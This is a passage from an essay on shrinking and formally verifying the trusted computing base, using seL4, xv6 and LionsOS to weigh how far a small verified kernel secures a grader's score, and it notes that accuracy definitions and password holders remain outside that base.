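Removing an assumption removes a term from the sum. The seL4 team verified the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Boyton removed an assumption about configuration by using a verified program that sets up a system's permissions from a formal description. A smaller component also takes less work to verify because, according to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

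A small kernel can still have critical bugs if it lacks a proof of correctness. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and notes that commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs, or about 1.7 per thousand lines, in xv6, a kernel that one person could read in a few days.

The reply is convincing for gaps in code, and partly so for configuration. It is weaker for an objective component, because a small kernel stays small by leaving work to other software. seL4 has no file system and no drivers, so a grader that reads files from a disk needs other software to provide both. If that software can change what the grader reads, it belongs to the trusted computing base for the score. Engineers may be able to verify much of it. The components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, mostly have fewer than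 500 lines each, and Heiser reports that early attempts suggest it is feasible to verify such components automatically.

Even then, someone would have to define what makes a prediction or a camera image accurate, and a smaller kernel doesn't make that easier. The kernel's size also doesn't affect how many people know the administrator's password.
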